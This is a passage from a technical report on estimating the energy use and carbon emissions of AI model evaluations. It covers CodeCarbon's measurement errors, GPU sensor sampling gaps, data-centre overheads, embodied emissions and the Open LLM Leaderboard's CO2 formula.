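A straight line describes these readings better than a factor does. The meter rose by 180 W while the processor reading rose by 131 W, a slope of 1.37. Extending the line back to zero leaves 45 W that the computer would draw regardless:

metered power ≈ 45 W + 1.37 × processor reading

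The line is rough because it is based on only two points. For a processor reading of 100 W, it gives 182 W at the wall, while the two factors in the table give 250 W and 164 W.

### Why the factor doesn't transfer to a data centre

The gap between the chips' readings and the meter can be very different on a server. In *An experimental comparison of software-based power meters* (2023), Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues tested nine tools on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight V100 GPUs, two Intel processors and 512 GB of memory. They ran three scientific computing benchmarks ten times each and compared the tools with an external meter that read the server's power once a second.

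When the benchmarks ran on the CPUs, the meter showed more than 1,000 W. The tools that recorded power over time, all based on RAPL (the CPU's energy counters), showed roughly 150 to 250 W, so their readings would have to be multiplied by at least four to match the meter. Much of the difference came from the eight idle GPUs, whose power these tools didn't count.

Jay and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the readings and found that, for each extra watt the tools reported, metered power rose by 1.17 W on the processor benchmarks and 1.18 W on the GPU benchmarks. They attribute the extra power to components such as the power supply and fans. After some GPU benchmarks, metered power took a while to return to its idle level, possibly because the fans were still cooling the chips. Measurements that stop when the task ends, whether from a tracker or a meter, miss this electricity.

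The slope is much lower than the 1.37 on the Threadripper. Jay and colleagues warn that the relationship may need to be worked out for each server design, or even each server. I think this is a strong reason against building one constant into CodeCarbon or multiplying a data-centre log by Fischer's 1.25 to 1.43.

A data centre operator can instead meter a few servers at different loads, using power strips that measure each outlet, and fit a line relating power to load for each type of server. These measurements don't include the electricity used to cool the building.

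### Why CodeCarbon once reported twice as much as other tools

Fischer found CodeCarbon's estimates too low, but Jay and colleagues had found that CodeCarbon 2.0.0 reported almost twice as much energy as other tools that use RAPL on the processor benchmarks. The higher figure is CodeCarbon's total, which includes memory, so it doesn't show that CodeCarbon misread the processors.

Jay and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely cause is CodeCarbon's old memory rule, which assigned 3 W to every 8 GB, or 192 W for 512 GB. That is about as much as the other tools reported for the processors and memory together. If the processors drew 180 W and the memory 25 W, the other tools would report 205 W, while CodeCarbon would report 180 + 192 = 372 W, or 1.8 times as much.

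Jay and colleagues describe no doubling in the GPU benchmarks, which fits this explanation. Eight busy GPUs can draw around 2,000 W, so an extra 192 W would add only about a tenth to the total.

A duplicated processor counter could also double a reading. The duplication fault that CodeCarbon fixed in version 3.1.0 is an unlikely cause, because it involved a counter interface introduced with Intel's tenth-generation chips, several generations after the processors in this server.

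Since version 3, CodeCarbon has counted 512 GB of memory as four 128 GB modules, which it estimates draw 20 W in total. If the old rule caused the doubling, the change removed nearly all of it. Running both versions on the same server would test this. Fischer's test used a version with the new rule, but on a different computer, so it can't isolate the effect of the change.

CodeCarbon's estimate came closer to the external meter's reading than those of the two similar Python libraries in the test, probably because its old overestimate for memory made up for some of the components it left out. Correcting the memory figure can therefore move the total further from the meter's reading. Online calculators based on catalogue wattages also came closer to the meter than the RAPL tools on two of the three benchmarks. Neither result means that the method measured the components better.

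### When CodeCarbon estimates the processor's power

All these comparisons become less certain when CodeCarbon can't read the processor's counters. It then falls back on an estimate with an error of about −60% to +190%, so it could report anything from 16 to 116 W where RAPL shows 40 W. CodeCarbon's maintainers say the error depends on both the processor and its load. They tested only machine mode, so the range doesn't apply to process mode.

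Machine mode's formula shows where such errors could arise. At 50% load, machine mode assigns a 125 W chip 26.6 W. If the chip actually draws 66 W, the estimate is 60% too low. An estimate can be 190% too high (2.9 times the real figure) only if the chip draws no more than about a third of its TDP, because the estimate can't exceed the TDP.

How much this matters depends on what else the computer is doing. In the next table, the processor draws 40 W in both cases and the memory estimate of 20 W is correct.

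| Task | Correct total | Total with the fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU at 340 W | 400 W | 376 to 476 W | −6% to +19% |
| No GPU | 60 W | 36 to 136 W | −40% to +127% |

An inaccurate processor estimate is tolerable for a model on a large GPU, but it can make the result almost useless for a small embedding model on a laptop.

RAPL isn't an exact standard either. The technical guide *HPC HW Power Monitoring* puts its typical accuracy at ±5 to 10% compared with external meters, and says its readings are estimates from performance counters and power models. Jay and colleagues say Intel's first version did estimate power this way, but that chips since the Haswell generation have measured it. They say AMD's version on its Zen chips is closer to Intel's early modelled one and sometimes gives inconsistent results. Even so, an error of 10% is small compared with the fallback's.

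### GPU sensors that miss part of the run

When a model runs on a GPU, the accuracy of the energy estimate usually depends most on the GPU's power sensor. In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 chip generations. On the cards they had physical access to, they placed a meter between the power supply and the GPU and sampled it 5,000 times a second.

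Yang and colleagues also wrote a program that switches the GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern. When the pattern repeats at the same rate as the readings, a sensor that averages power over the whole interval between readings should give a steady value halfway between the two levels. It did on an RTX 3090, but on an A100 the readings swung up and down, which meant that the sensor covered only part of each interval. They then calculated the readings that different lengths of coverage would produce, and chose the length whose readings best matched the real ones.

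| GPU and type of reading | New reading every | Time covered by each reading |
|---|---|---|
| V100 and P100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "average" | 100 ms | 1 second |
| RTX 3090, "instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| GH200, GPU activity | 100 ms | 20 ms |

An A100's power sensor misses 75% of the running time because it measures only 25 ms of every 100 ms. As with once-a-second samples, the error is largest when the GPU's power changes in step with the sensor. If a GPU alternates between 50 ms at 400 W and 50 ms at 100 W, the sensor can report 400 W every time or 100 W every time, which is 60% above or below the true average of 250 W. The user can't control when the sensor measures, because its cycle starts when the computer boots. Yang and colleagues got readings from 80 to 200 W for the same short program on an A100.

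A long evaluation run is less vulnerable to this error because batches of text differ in length. The busy periods therefore drift relative to the sensor's window, and high and low readings tend to cancel out. They have less chance to cancel out when a task takes only a second or two, or repeats identical batches.

For nine real programs, including image and language models, Yang and colleagues compared a single run with a more careful procedure. The average error fell from 39.27% to 4.89%. The procedure has three parts:

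1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds. If the sensor has gaps, add eight short delays, spaced evenly, so that the window falls on different parts of the program.
2. Repeat the whole trial four times, with a random delay before each.
3. Discard the first readings, taken while the reported power is still rising, and shift the others to line up with the work that produced them.

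The delays alone greatly reduce how much the error varies between trials. In one test on an A100, with a pattern that repeated every 100 ms, the standard deviation of the error was up to 30% without delays and below 5% with 25 ms delays.

These findings may not apply fully to CodeCarbon. Yang and colleagues tested power readings, while CodeCarbon uses the GPU's cumulative energy counter when there is one. The counter has the same gaps if the chip fills it from the same samples, which cover only part of the time, but not if the chip measures continuously. The findings apply more directly when CodeCarbon can't use the counter and samples the power once a second.

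On the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one package, the "instant" reading is labeled as the GPU's but also covers the processor and presumably the memory. Software that adds a separate processor reading would count the processor twice. Yang and colleagues' tests end with the GH200's generation, Hopper, so they don't show how NVIDIA's later GPUs behave. The group keeps a public spreadsheet of results and planned to add new GPUs to it.

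### Reading the counters too often

Measuring more often to catch short changes in power has a drawback, because the measuring software also uses electricity. In *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?*, Diamond and Stoico (2026) made CodeCarbon and four other existing tools read RAPL 1,000 times a second, which required modifying CodeCarbon. The tools lengthened the benchmarks' running time by 0.25% to 46.75%, and CodeCarbon and Scaphandre caused the largest slowdowns.

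Taking the measurement accounts for very little of the extra work. In a 30-second test, another tool, PowerJoular, spent only 0.06% of its computing time getting the value from the processor, compared with about 23% opening files and about 41% reading them. Diamond and Stoico wrote a simpler tool that keeps its output file open and saves measurements in batches, and it barely slowed the benchmarks.

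The slowdown from taking readings is negligible at CodeCarbon's normal settings. If it is proportional to the number of readings, a slowdown of 46.75% at 1,000 readings a second falls to about 0.05% at one a second and 0.003% at one every 15 seconds. Jay and colleagues directly measured the extra energy for their tools at ordinary sampling rates, and it averaged less than 1%.

### Errors that repetition can't remove

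Averaging repeated runs reduces random error, which pushes some results up and others down, but not bias, which pushes every result in the same direction. If the random errors are independent, averaging n runs divides their typical size by √n.

Suppose a task uses 100 Wh, CodeCarbon misses 25 Wh of it on every run, and its estimates vary randomly by about 4 Wh between runs. One run gives about 75 ± 4 Wh. The average of 16 runs gives about 75 ± 1 Wh, which looks more reliable but is still 25 Wh too low.

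Yang and colleagues found the same thing with real hardware. After the careful procedure, the errors differed by only about 0.25% from one program to another, yet the estimates were still about 4.6% too low on an RTX 3090 and 5.4% too low on an A100. The cause is that each card measures its current with a small resistor, whose resistance can differ slightly from its nominal value. NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy as ±5 W, but they found that ±5% is closer, which is ±35 W on a GPU that draws 700 W. Comparing the card with an external meter once and correcting later readings accordingly removes nearly all of this error.

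Whether an error counts as bias can depend on what changes between runs. The resistor makes one card read too low every time, but another card may read too high, so the errors may average out over many cards. Leaving out power supply losses makes the estimate too low on every computer, so that error doesn't average out. Repeating a task in the same place doesn't correct a wrong carbon intensity either.

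### An uncertainty range for one task

Suppose Fischer's workstation were somewhere in the United States and CodeCarbon logged 0.20 kWh for a task. CodeCarbon would multiply that by the national carbon intensity of 350 g/kWh and report 70 g of CO2e.

Dividing 0.20 kWh by 0.8 and by 0.7 corrects for the known bias and gives a range of 0.25 to 0.286 kWh. The reader then chooses a range for carbon intensity based on what they know about the grid. Multiplying the two low values together, and then the two high values, gives the lower and upper ends of the emissions range.

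| What the reader knows about the grid | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 350 g/kWh is exactly right | 350 g/kWh | 88 to 100 g |
| 350 g/kWh is right to within 20% | 280 to 420 g/kWh | 70 to 120 g |
| The computer is in West Virginia | 840 to 893 g/kWh | 210 to 255 g |
| The computer is in an unknown US state | 24 to 893 g/kWh | 6 to 255 g |

The West Virginia row uses the two published values from Patterson and CodeCarbon. With the state set correctly, CodeCarbon would have reported 179 g, which is below the entire corrected range. Writing "179 g ± 10%" would be misleading, because the estimate is likely to be too low, not too high.

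The full range assumes that both errors could be at their worst together. If they are independent, and the ranges represent typical errors instead of limits, a narrower result is reasonable. The corrected energy is 0.268 kWh ± 6.7%. With a carbon intensity of 350 g/kWh ± 20%, the combined error is:

√(6.7² + 20²) ≈ 21%

This gives 94 g ± 20 g, or 74 to 114 g. The energy error adds only about one percentage point to the grid error, so a better power meter would hardly narrow the range. Finding out which grid supplied the computer would help far more, because in the unknown-state row the carbon intensity varies by a factor of 37 and the corrected energy by a factor of 1.14.

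For a task that runs only on a processor whose counters CodeCarbon can't read, however, giving CodeCarbon access to the counters would narrow the range of possible emissions more than a better grid figure would. If the 0.20 kWh is all processor energy from the fallback, the RAPL reading might have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.50 kWh. At exactly 350 g/kWh, that is 24 to 175 g, excluding the rest of the computer.

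## What the estimate leaves out

CodeCarbon estimates emissions from the processor, GPU and memory of one computer while a task runs. Even if it measured all three perfectly, it would miss emissions from other equipment, from manufacturing the hardware and from work done before the run. The set of sources an estimate counts is called its system boundary.

GritLM-7B took 3.11 hours to run the shortened English MTEB on an H100. At an assumed 700 W and the world average of 475 g/kWh, the GPU alone accounts for 2.18 kWh and 1.03 kg of CO2e. Counting more than the GPU would raise the emissions estimate.

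### The rest of the server and the network

Inside a server, the power supply, fans, disks and network cards also use electricity. Outside the server, the computers that manage a data centre's machines and the switches that connect them use electricity too. CodeCarbon's maintainers say disks and networks usually use little electricity in local experiments, but can matter when a job mostly moves or stores data.

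Epoch AI, a research group, estimated these additions from the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 systems at peak operation. For every 100 W that the GPUs draw, the whole server draws 153 W, and all the computing equipment together draws 174 W. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) applied the same ratio to a cluster of H100s in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, though the GB200 is a newer design. Epoch AI's figures raise the energy estimate for the GritLM run from 2.18 kWh to 3.33 kWh for the server and 3.80 kWh for all the computing equipment.

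The ratios apply only to the GPU's energy. The extra 53 W in the server includes power drawn by the processor and memory, so multiplying CodeCarbon's total by 1.53 would count that power twice.

Storage uses electricity even when nobody is running the benchmark. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) uses a 2019 estimate of 99 kWh a year per terabyte stored in the cloud, including a backup copy and cooling. At that rate, keeping the 15 GB MrTidyRetrieval dataset online for a year takes about 1.5 kWh, while the small model in the earlier download example needed only 0.054 kWh to encode and score it. But many people can share one stored copy, so a single run's share may be tiny. Each download also uses about 0.1 kWh in the network, according to another estimate in the same paper.

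### Cooling and other building overhead

A data centre also uses electricity for cooling, lighting and power conversion outside the computing equipment. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) reflects this overhead.

Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that average PUE is still improving. According to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the survey average is 1.52, and new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. Many older buildings keep the average up. Google reports 1.09 across its data centres, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.0. These figures are annual averages, whereas Epoch AI estimates a PUE of 1.4 for peak operation.

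With Google's PUE, the GritLM run's 3.80 kWh becomes 4.14 kWh. With the survey average, it becomes 5.77 kWh.

PUE doesn't correct for the parts of a server that CodeCarbon misses, such as fans and power supplies, because they count as computing equipment. Suppose a task uses 1 kWh at the server's plug and CodeCarbon logs 0.75 kWh. In a building with a PUE of 1.2, the true total is 1.2 kWh, but setting the correct PUE in CodeCarbon gives only 0.9 kWh.

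A data center with a lower PUE doesn't always use less electricity. Suppose the computing equipment in a building draws 1,000 kW, including 100 kW for server fans, and cooling and other overhead draw 200 kW. The PUE is 1.2. If the operator removes the fans without adding cooling, total power falls from 1,200 to 1,100 kW, but the PUE rises to 1.22.

### Machines waiting for work

Companies that offer AI models online keep spare machines running for sudden demand and breakdowns. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) found that idle machines accounted for 10% of the electricity behind a typical prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. That is about 12% of what the active machines used. Adding 12% to the GritLM run's electricity use brings it to 4.64 kWh in a data centre with Google's PUE, or 6.46 kWh in an average one.

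A research cluster may have a very different idle share. The Noor team ran its early experiments on a supercomputer with a reported idle power of about 150 W per GPU, including processor cores and infrastructure. At that rate, a GPU that stays reserved but idle for 12 hours after an evaluation uses another 1.8 kWh, which CodeCarbon misses because it has already stopped.

Published figures for idle power can look inconsistent because some are percentages of rated power and others are percentages of average power. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, or 30% in one scenario. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts idle power at about 60% of average power. For a server that averages a third of its rated power, 60% of average power equals 20% of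 rated power.

### Charging a run for making the chip

The emissions from making, transporting and disposing of equipment are its embodied emissions. To charge part of them to one run, accountants spread them over the hours that the equipment will be in use:

embodied emissions of a run = footprint of the equipment × hours of the run ÷ hours of use over its lifetime

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, had no manufacturer's figure for the H100. They borrowed an estimate of 3,700 kg for a server with eight GPUs, or 463 kg per GPU, and assumed a life of four years (35,040 hours). For the GritLM run:

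463 kg × 3.11 h ÷ 35,040 h ≈ 0.041 kg

NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* now gives a footprint of 1,312 kg CO2e for a board with eight H100s, or 164 kg per GPU. Memory accounts for 42% of the total. The figure covers emissions from raw materials to the factory gate and excludes the rest of the server. It was reviewed by outside experts and is an improvement on a borrowed estimate. Morrison, Smith and Strubell still wrote in 2026 that GPU manufacturers don't disclose this data.

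The result depends on the footprint, the lifetime and how much of that time the chip is in use:

| Footprint per GPU | Lifetime | Share of time in use | Charged to the 3.11-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 kg (board only) | 4 years | 100% | 15 g |
| 463 kg (whole server) | 6 years | 100% | 27 g |
| 463 kg | 4 years | 100% | 41 g |
| 463 kg | 4 years | 50% | 82 g |

A GPU that sits idle half the time spreads its footprint over half as many useful hours, so each run's share doubles. Smith and colleagues assume AI chips last five years, which is between the two lifetimes in the table.

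Manufacturing emissions assigned to an evaluation are a share of those already released in making the chip. Cancelling one evaluation therefore avoids none of them, though steady demand for evaluations can lead someone to buy more chips.

With the 41 g charge, the GritLM run comes to more than twice the GPU-only figure:

| What the estimate counts | PUE of 1.09 | PUE of 1.52 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1.03 kg | 1.03 kg |
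| Plus the rest of the server | 1.58 kg | 1.58 kg |
| Plus network and management equipment | 1.80 kg | 1.80 kg |
| Plus cooling and other overhead | 1.97 kg | 2.74 kg |
| Plus machines on standby | 2.20 kg | 3.07 kg |
| Plus manufacture | 2.24 kg | 3.11 kg |

CodeCarbon's own figure would normally fall between the first two rows. The second decimal place is there only to make the last step visible.

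Manufacture adds less than 2% here, but its share is larger on a clean grid. At Vermont's 24 g/kWh, the 4.64 kWh of electricity emits 111 g, and the same 41 g from manufacture makes up 27% of the total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates that manufacture's share of emissions for AI models trained over the past decade ranged from 12% to 58%, with a median of 23%. The share varied mainly with the carbon intensity of the electricity.

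### Does operation or manufacture emit more?

Schneider and colleagues at Google estimated the lifetime emissions of five generations of the company's AI chips, called TPUs. They combined measurements of electricity use across Google's fleet with manufacturing data, assuming a six-year lifetime. Running the chips accounted for about 70% of lifetime emissions under market-based accounting, which credits Google's clean energy purchases, and about 90% under location-based accounting.

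The embodied emissions (those from manufacture) of one TPU v6e, including its share of the host computer and the building, are 692 kg. Its lifetime operational emissions are 2,141 kg (76% of the total) with market-based accounting or 5,759 kg (89%) with location-based accounting. If Google could match 90% of its electricity use with local clean energy hour by hour, operational emissions would fall to about 509 kg, and manufacture would account for more than half of the total.

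*Chasing Carbon*, a 2021 paper by Gupta and colleagues, had concluded that most of the emissions of cloud companies came from construction and hardware. It relied on the environmental reports of Facebook and Google. In his essay for SIGARCH, David Patterson, a co-author of the TPU study, gives three reasons for the disagreement:

- Many cloud companies buy unbundled certificates, which make their reported operational emissions look small.
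- Corporate reports generally count all of a machine's manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase instead of spreading them over its life.
- The 2021 paper included storage and general-purpose servers, which use less electricity than AI servers.

The TPU v6e shows how much the second reason can matter. A corporate report for the chip's first year would count all 692 kg of its embodied emissions but only a sixth of its lifetime market-based operational emissions, or 357 kg. Manufacture would make up 66% of that year's total, compared with 24% over the chip's life. The two methods would give the same share for a company that replaced a sixth of its chips each year without adding more. Cloud companies have been expanding quickly, so their annual reports give extra weight to manufacture.

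Spreading emissions over the chip's life is the better method for an evaluation run, because a run uses only a few hours of that life. Google has an interest in the result, but its location-based figure doesn't depend on its energy purchases. Google also estimates higher manufacturing emissions than NVIDIA does. It puts making and transporting one TPU v5p at 585 kg, about 3.6 times the figure for an H100. The v5p has only slightly more memory than the H100, so differences in what each company counts may explain part of the gap.

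### One Gemini prompt with two boundaries

Elsworth and colleagues applied a narrow and a comprehensive boundary to the same service. These are their figures for the median text prompt to Gemini in May 2025:

| Electricity use | Narrow | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Processor and memory | Not counted | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines | Not counted | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | Not counted | 0.02 Wh |
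| Total | 0.10 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The comprehensive total is 2.4 times the narrow one, but the wider boundary explains only part of the difference. For the narrow figure, Elsworth and colleagues used data from only the most efficient 10% of data centres, to imitate a benchmark on a busy machine. This lowers the figure for the chips from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh. Across all the data centres, widening the boundary raises the estimate from 0.14 to 0.24 Wh, a factor of about 1.7.

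CodeCarbon's boundary covers the first two rows, which account for 0.20 of the 0.24 Wh. CodeCarbon would probably capture a smaller share on a benchmark developer's own machine, because Google measured electricity at the power supplies, which should include some that the chips' own sensors miss, and because few data centres have a PUE as low as Google's.

How a machine runs the model can change the energy figure more than the measurement boundary does. Elsworth and colleagues compare two public measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, one of about 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other of about 0.28 Wh. One reason may be that some benchmarks process a single prompt at a time, while online services process many together.

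Multiplying the Gemini median of 0.24 Wh per prompt by the number of questions in a benchmark would give a misleading estimate of its energy use. In *Don't Pass@k*, each answer to a mathematics question took an average of 139.6 GPU-seconds. At 350 to 700 W, the GPU alone would use 14 to 27 Wh per answer, roughly 60 to 110 times the Gemini figure. The median is also a poor guide to prompts that use a lot of energy, because it is the average for whichever model handles the middle prompt when Google ranks its models by energy use. The figure goes out of date quickly, since the energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year.

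Elsworth and colleagues report emissions of 0.03 g per prompt, using Google's market-based factor of 94 g/kWh. Of that total, 0.01 g comes mainly from making the hardware. With the location-based factor of 345 g/kWh, the total would be about 0.09 g. The accounting method therefore changes the emissions figure more than the boundary changes the energy figure.

### The work before the published run

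Before a team publishes a score, it has usually fixed bugs, rewritten prompts and abandoned unsuccessful experiments. If a team tests ten prompts on a fifth of a benchmark, then runs the whole benchmark once with the best prompt, the tests use twice as much energy as the final run. The total is then three times the published figure, which covers only the final run.

Benchmark developers seldom publish such totals, but some model developers have published them for training. At the Allen Institute for AI, 813 development runs emitted 159 tonnes of CO2e and the final training runs emitted 312 tonnes, according to the 2025 paper by Morrison and colleagues. Together, they emitted 1.5 times as much as final training alone, the same factor that ProMoral-Bench assumed for its retries and tuning.

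For the institute's newer Olmo 3 models, development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%, making the total 5.6 times that of the final runs. Morrison and colleagues (2026) compare this with an earlier development share of about 50% of total compute. But in the 2025 paper, 50% was the ratio of development to final training. Development's share of the total was 41% of GPU-hours and 34% of operational emissions, so the share grew more than the 2026 paper suggests.

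The paper attributes the growth to extra training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours for the first and largest stage, and more than 91% for every stage after the main training. Testing a finished model involves different work, so neither 1.5 nor 5.6 can be applied directly as a correction for a benchmark. An evaluator can get a better figure by leaving the tracker on from the first test.

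The share of emissions from development also depends on where the work happens. Lakim and colleagues estimated the emissions of Noor, a project to build Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters, at 36.5 tonnes, excluding hardware manufacture. Early experiments and data processing used 22% of the electricity but caused only 4% of the emissions, because most of that work ran on a low-carbon grid in Luxembourg. Main training, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, caused 65% of the emissions. Three round trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi for four scientists caused 18%, or more than 6 tonnes, and data storage in Bahrain caused 12%.

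Developers also test models during training to see whether they are improving. The Noor project planned to save a copy of each model after every 10 billion of its 150 billion training tokens, which gives 15 copies of each of four models. Lakim and colleagues wanted the copies for later analysis and don't describe testing them all. Running an evaluation the size of GritLM's on all 60 copies, at 2.2 kg each, would emit 132 kg. That is less than 1% of Noor's main training emissions, but 15 times what testing only the four finished models would emit. If the tests run inside the training job, adding their emissions to the job's total would count them twice.

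Some kinds of training closely resemble evaluation. In the reinforcement learning used for Olmo 3, the model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and the results guide further training. Generating the answers took 87% of the energy for the final training stages of the larger reasoning model. Anyone reporting evaluation emissions has to state whether the total includes this work.

### Water and metals

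An estimate in CO2e doesn't include the water a run uses. Some data centres evaporate water for cooling, and many power stations evaporate it to generate electricity. The 2025 paper by Morrison and colleagues gives figures for electricity generation at two sites. Iowa's electricity has a carbon intensity only 6% higher than the Texas supplier's (352 g/kWh against 332), but generating it uses 2.4 times as much water (3.10 litres per kWh against 1.29). Generating the 4.64 kWh for the GritLM run would use about 14 litres of water in Iowa and 6 in Texas.

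Water estimates also differ in what they include. Elsworth and colleagues' figure of 0.26 mL per Gemini prompt covers cooling in Google's data centres but leaves out the water used by power stations. At the Texas rate, generating the prompt's 0.24 Wh would add 0.31 mL and more than double the total. By contrast, the Allen Institute's data centre recirculates its cooling water and evaporates none, so all the water in its operational figures comes from power generation.

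Reducing carbon emissions can increase water use. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of large data centre operators, notes that using water on site can often lower PUE. A data centre that switches to evaporative cooling may therefore use less electricity and emit less CO2e per run while taking more water from the local supply. The harm depends on how scarce water is there, which a figure in litres doesn't show.

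Metal depletion comes almost entirely from making the hardware. Morand and colleagues put the manufacturing share at 99% on average for the models they studied. Replacing GPUs early with more efficient ones can lower the emissions that CodeCarbon logs for each run, but it also uses up more metal.

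## What comparisons of evaluation emissions can show

An estimate that leaves out cooling, manufacture and failed runs can still show which of two runs emitted more, if it omits the same proportion of each run's emissions. People use published figures to support four kinds of conclusion, and each requires holding different conditions constant.

| Conclusion | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
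| Model A is more efficient than model B | Questions, hardware, software, numerical precision, batch size, carbon intensity and the rule for ending an answer |
| One task costs more than another | Model, hardware, software and batch size, with a common unit such as one text or one token |
| A new benchmark version is cheaper than the old one | Model, type and number of GPUs, software and batch size |
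| A model with low evaluation emissions will have low emissions in use | Length of inputs and answers, hardware, software, and how busy the GPUs are |

### Which errors cancel

If CodeCarbon records 75% of the metered energy for both models, the ratio of their energy use is correct, but the difference in watt-hours is 25% too small. An error that adds the same amount to both models changes the ratio but not the difference. For example, if two models use 200 and 100 Wh and downloading the dataset adds 100 Wh to each, the difference is still 100 Wh, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

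Idle energy grows with running time, so it cancels out in a comparison between models only if they run for equally long. If a computer draws 10 W when idle, a model that runs for 10 seconds uses 100 J of idle energy, and one that runs for 40 seconds uses 400 J. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), a study of models that interpret images on small NVIDIA Jetson computers, nevertheless treats idle power as a constant offset that cancels in comparisons between models.

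Errors that vary between models don't cancel when the models are compared. On Fischer's workstation, CodeCarbon generally missed 20 to 30% of the electricity, depending on the model. Two models that each used 100 Wh could therefore be logged at 80 and 70 Wh. If one logged figure is less than about 14% higher than the other, either model could have used more electricity.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard's CO2 column

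Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, has published emissions estimates for far more models than any of the studies so far. Its *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) compared scores and emissions for 2,742 models from its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open language models on a fixed set of tests.

The formula is in Hugging Face's *C02 calculation*. It assumes that eight H100 GPUs each draw their maximum of 0.7 kW, or 5.6 kW together, on Virginia's grid:

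emissions = 5.6 kW × hours × 269.8 g/kWh ≈ 1.51 kg × hours

Only running time differs between models in these estimates, so the CO2 figures are proportional to running time. A model listed at 5 kg ran for about 3.3 hours. The carbon intensity is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Running times can be compared fairly here because Hugging Face used the same hardware and software method for every model, but they don't measure energy use. *TokenJoule* (2026), a paper on predicting the energy use of language models, points out that running time depends on the slowest part of the system, while energy depends on the total work of the processors and memory.

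A GPU that is waiting for data takes longer to finish but draws less power. Suppose model A runs for three hours with the GPUs at 30% of their maximum power, and model B runs for two hours at 90%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions by the leaderboard's formula | 4.5 kg | 3.0 kg |
| GPU energy at the real power | 5.0 kWh | 10.1 kWh |
| Emissions from that energy | 1.4 kg | 2.7 kg |

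The formula puts model B ahead, though it uses twice as much energy.

Differences in power this large do occur. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Jae-Won Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared measured GPU energy with estimates based on maximum power. The estimates were nearly always too high, by a factor of 4.1 for CodeGemma 2B on H100s. Because the error varied from model to model, such estimates could rank models in the wrong order.

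### Size and mixture-of-experts models

Hugging Face found that larger models generally had higher emissions, and that scores rose more slowly than emissions. The best models had average scores of around 45, while community models with fewer than 10 billion parameters reached 35 with emissions of less than 5 kg. It is plausible that larger models have higher emissions, since they do more computation for each token, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the formula uses the same power for small and large models.

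The result for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models is less certain. They use only some of their parameters for each token, which should save computation. But Hugging Face found that these models scored relatively poorly for their emissions, because some took extremely long to run.

Measurements on faster software suggest the opposite. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured several Qwen 3 models, each at its most efficient settings. An ordinary model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as an MoE model with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Size still affected energy use. A 235-billion-parameter MoE model needed more GPUs to hold it and used more energy than the 32-billion-parameter model.

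The two studies tested different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. They also used different software. Hugging Face used general-purpose software to split models between GPUs, while Chung and colleagues used vLLM, which is built to serve language models quickly. The leaderboard's MoE models may have been slow because the general-purpose software ran them inefficiently. Hugging Face lists these models' high emissions as an open question.

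The MoE labels are a smaller source of doubt, because Hugging Face's model comparison tool marks a model as MoE if its description contains "moe" or "mixtral" anywhere. A model that isn't MoE would be mislabeled if its description compared it with Mixtral, a well-known MoE model.

### Why fine-tunes could look cleaner

Hugging Face's most surprising finding was that community fine-tunes tended to emit less than the official models they started from. A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further, usually for a particular style or purpose. The company's closer look at individual families shows a mixed pattern:

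| Family | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, about 70 billion parameters | Base models and community fine-tunes similar; official fine-tunes about twice as high |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | Base model well above its fine-tunes |
| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 7 to 8 billion | Base models about twice as high as fine-tunes |
| Qwen2 and Mistral v0.3, about 7 billion | Community fine-tunes higher |

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so each token takes about the same computation as before. If a fine-tuned model finishes a benchmark in half the time the original took on the same hardware and software, the most likely reason is that it generated fewer tokens.

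The test settings could produce that difference. The leaderboard's IFEval test checks whether a model follows instructions such as "use no capital letters". Hugging Face allowed up to 1,280 new tokens for this test and set no stop sequence, which is a piece of text that ends the answer when the model generates it. A fine-tuned model usually ends its answer with a special end token, but a base model has learned to continue text, so it may keep writing until it reaches the limit.

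In one of Hugging Face's examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B responded to a request for a travel itinerary without commas by repeating a made-up rule about word length for 5,475 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is close to the 1,280-token limit. A fine-tuned version that answered in 320 tokens would generate a quarter as many and take perhaps a quarter of the time. A developer using the base model in a product would set a stop sequence, which would remove most of this difference.

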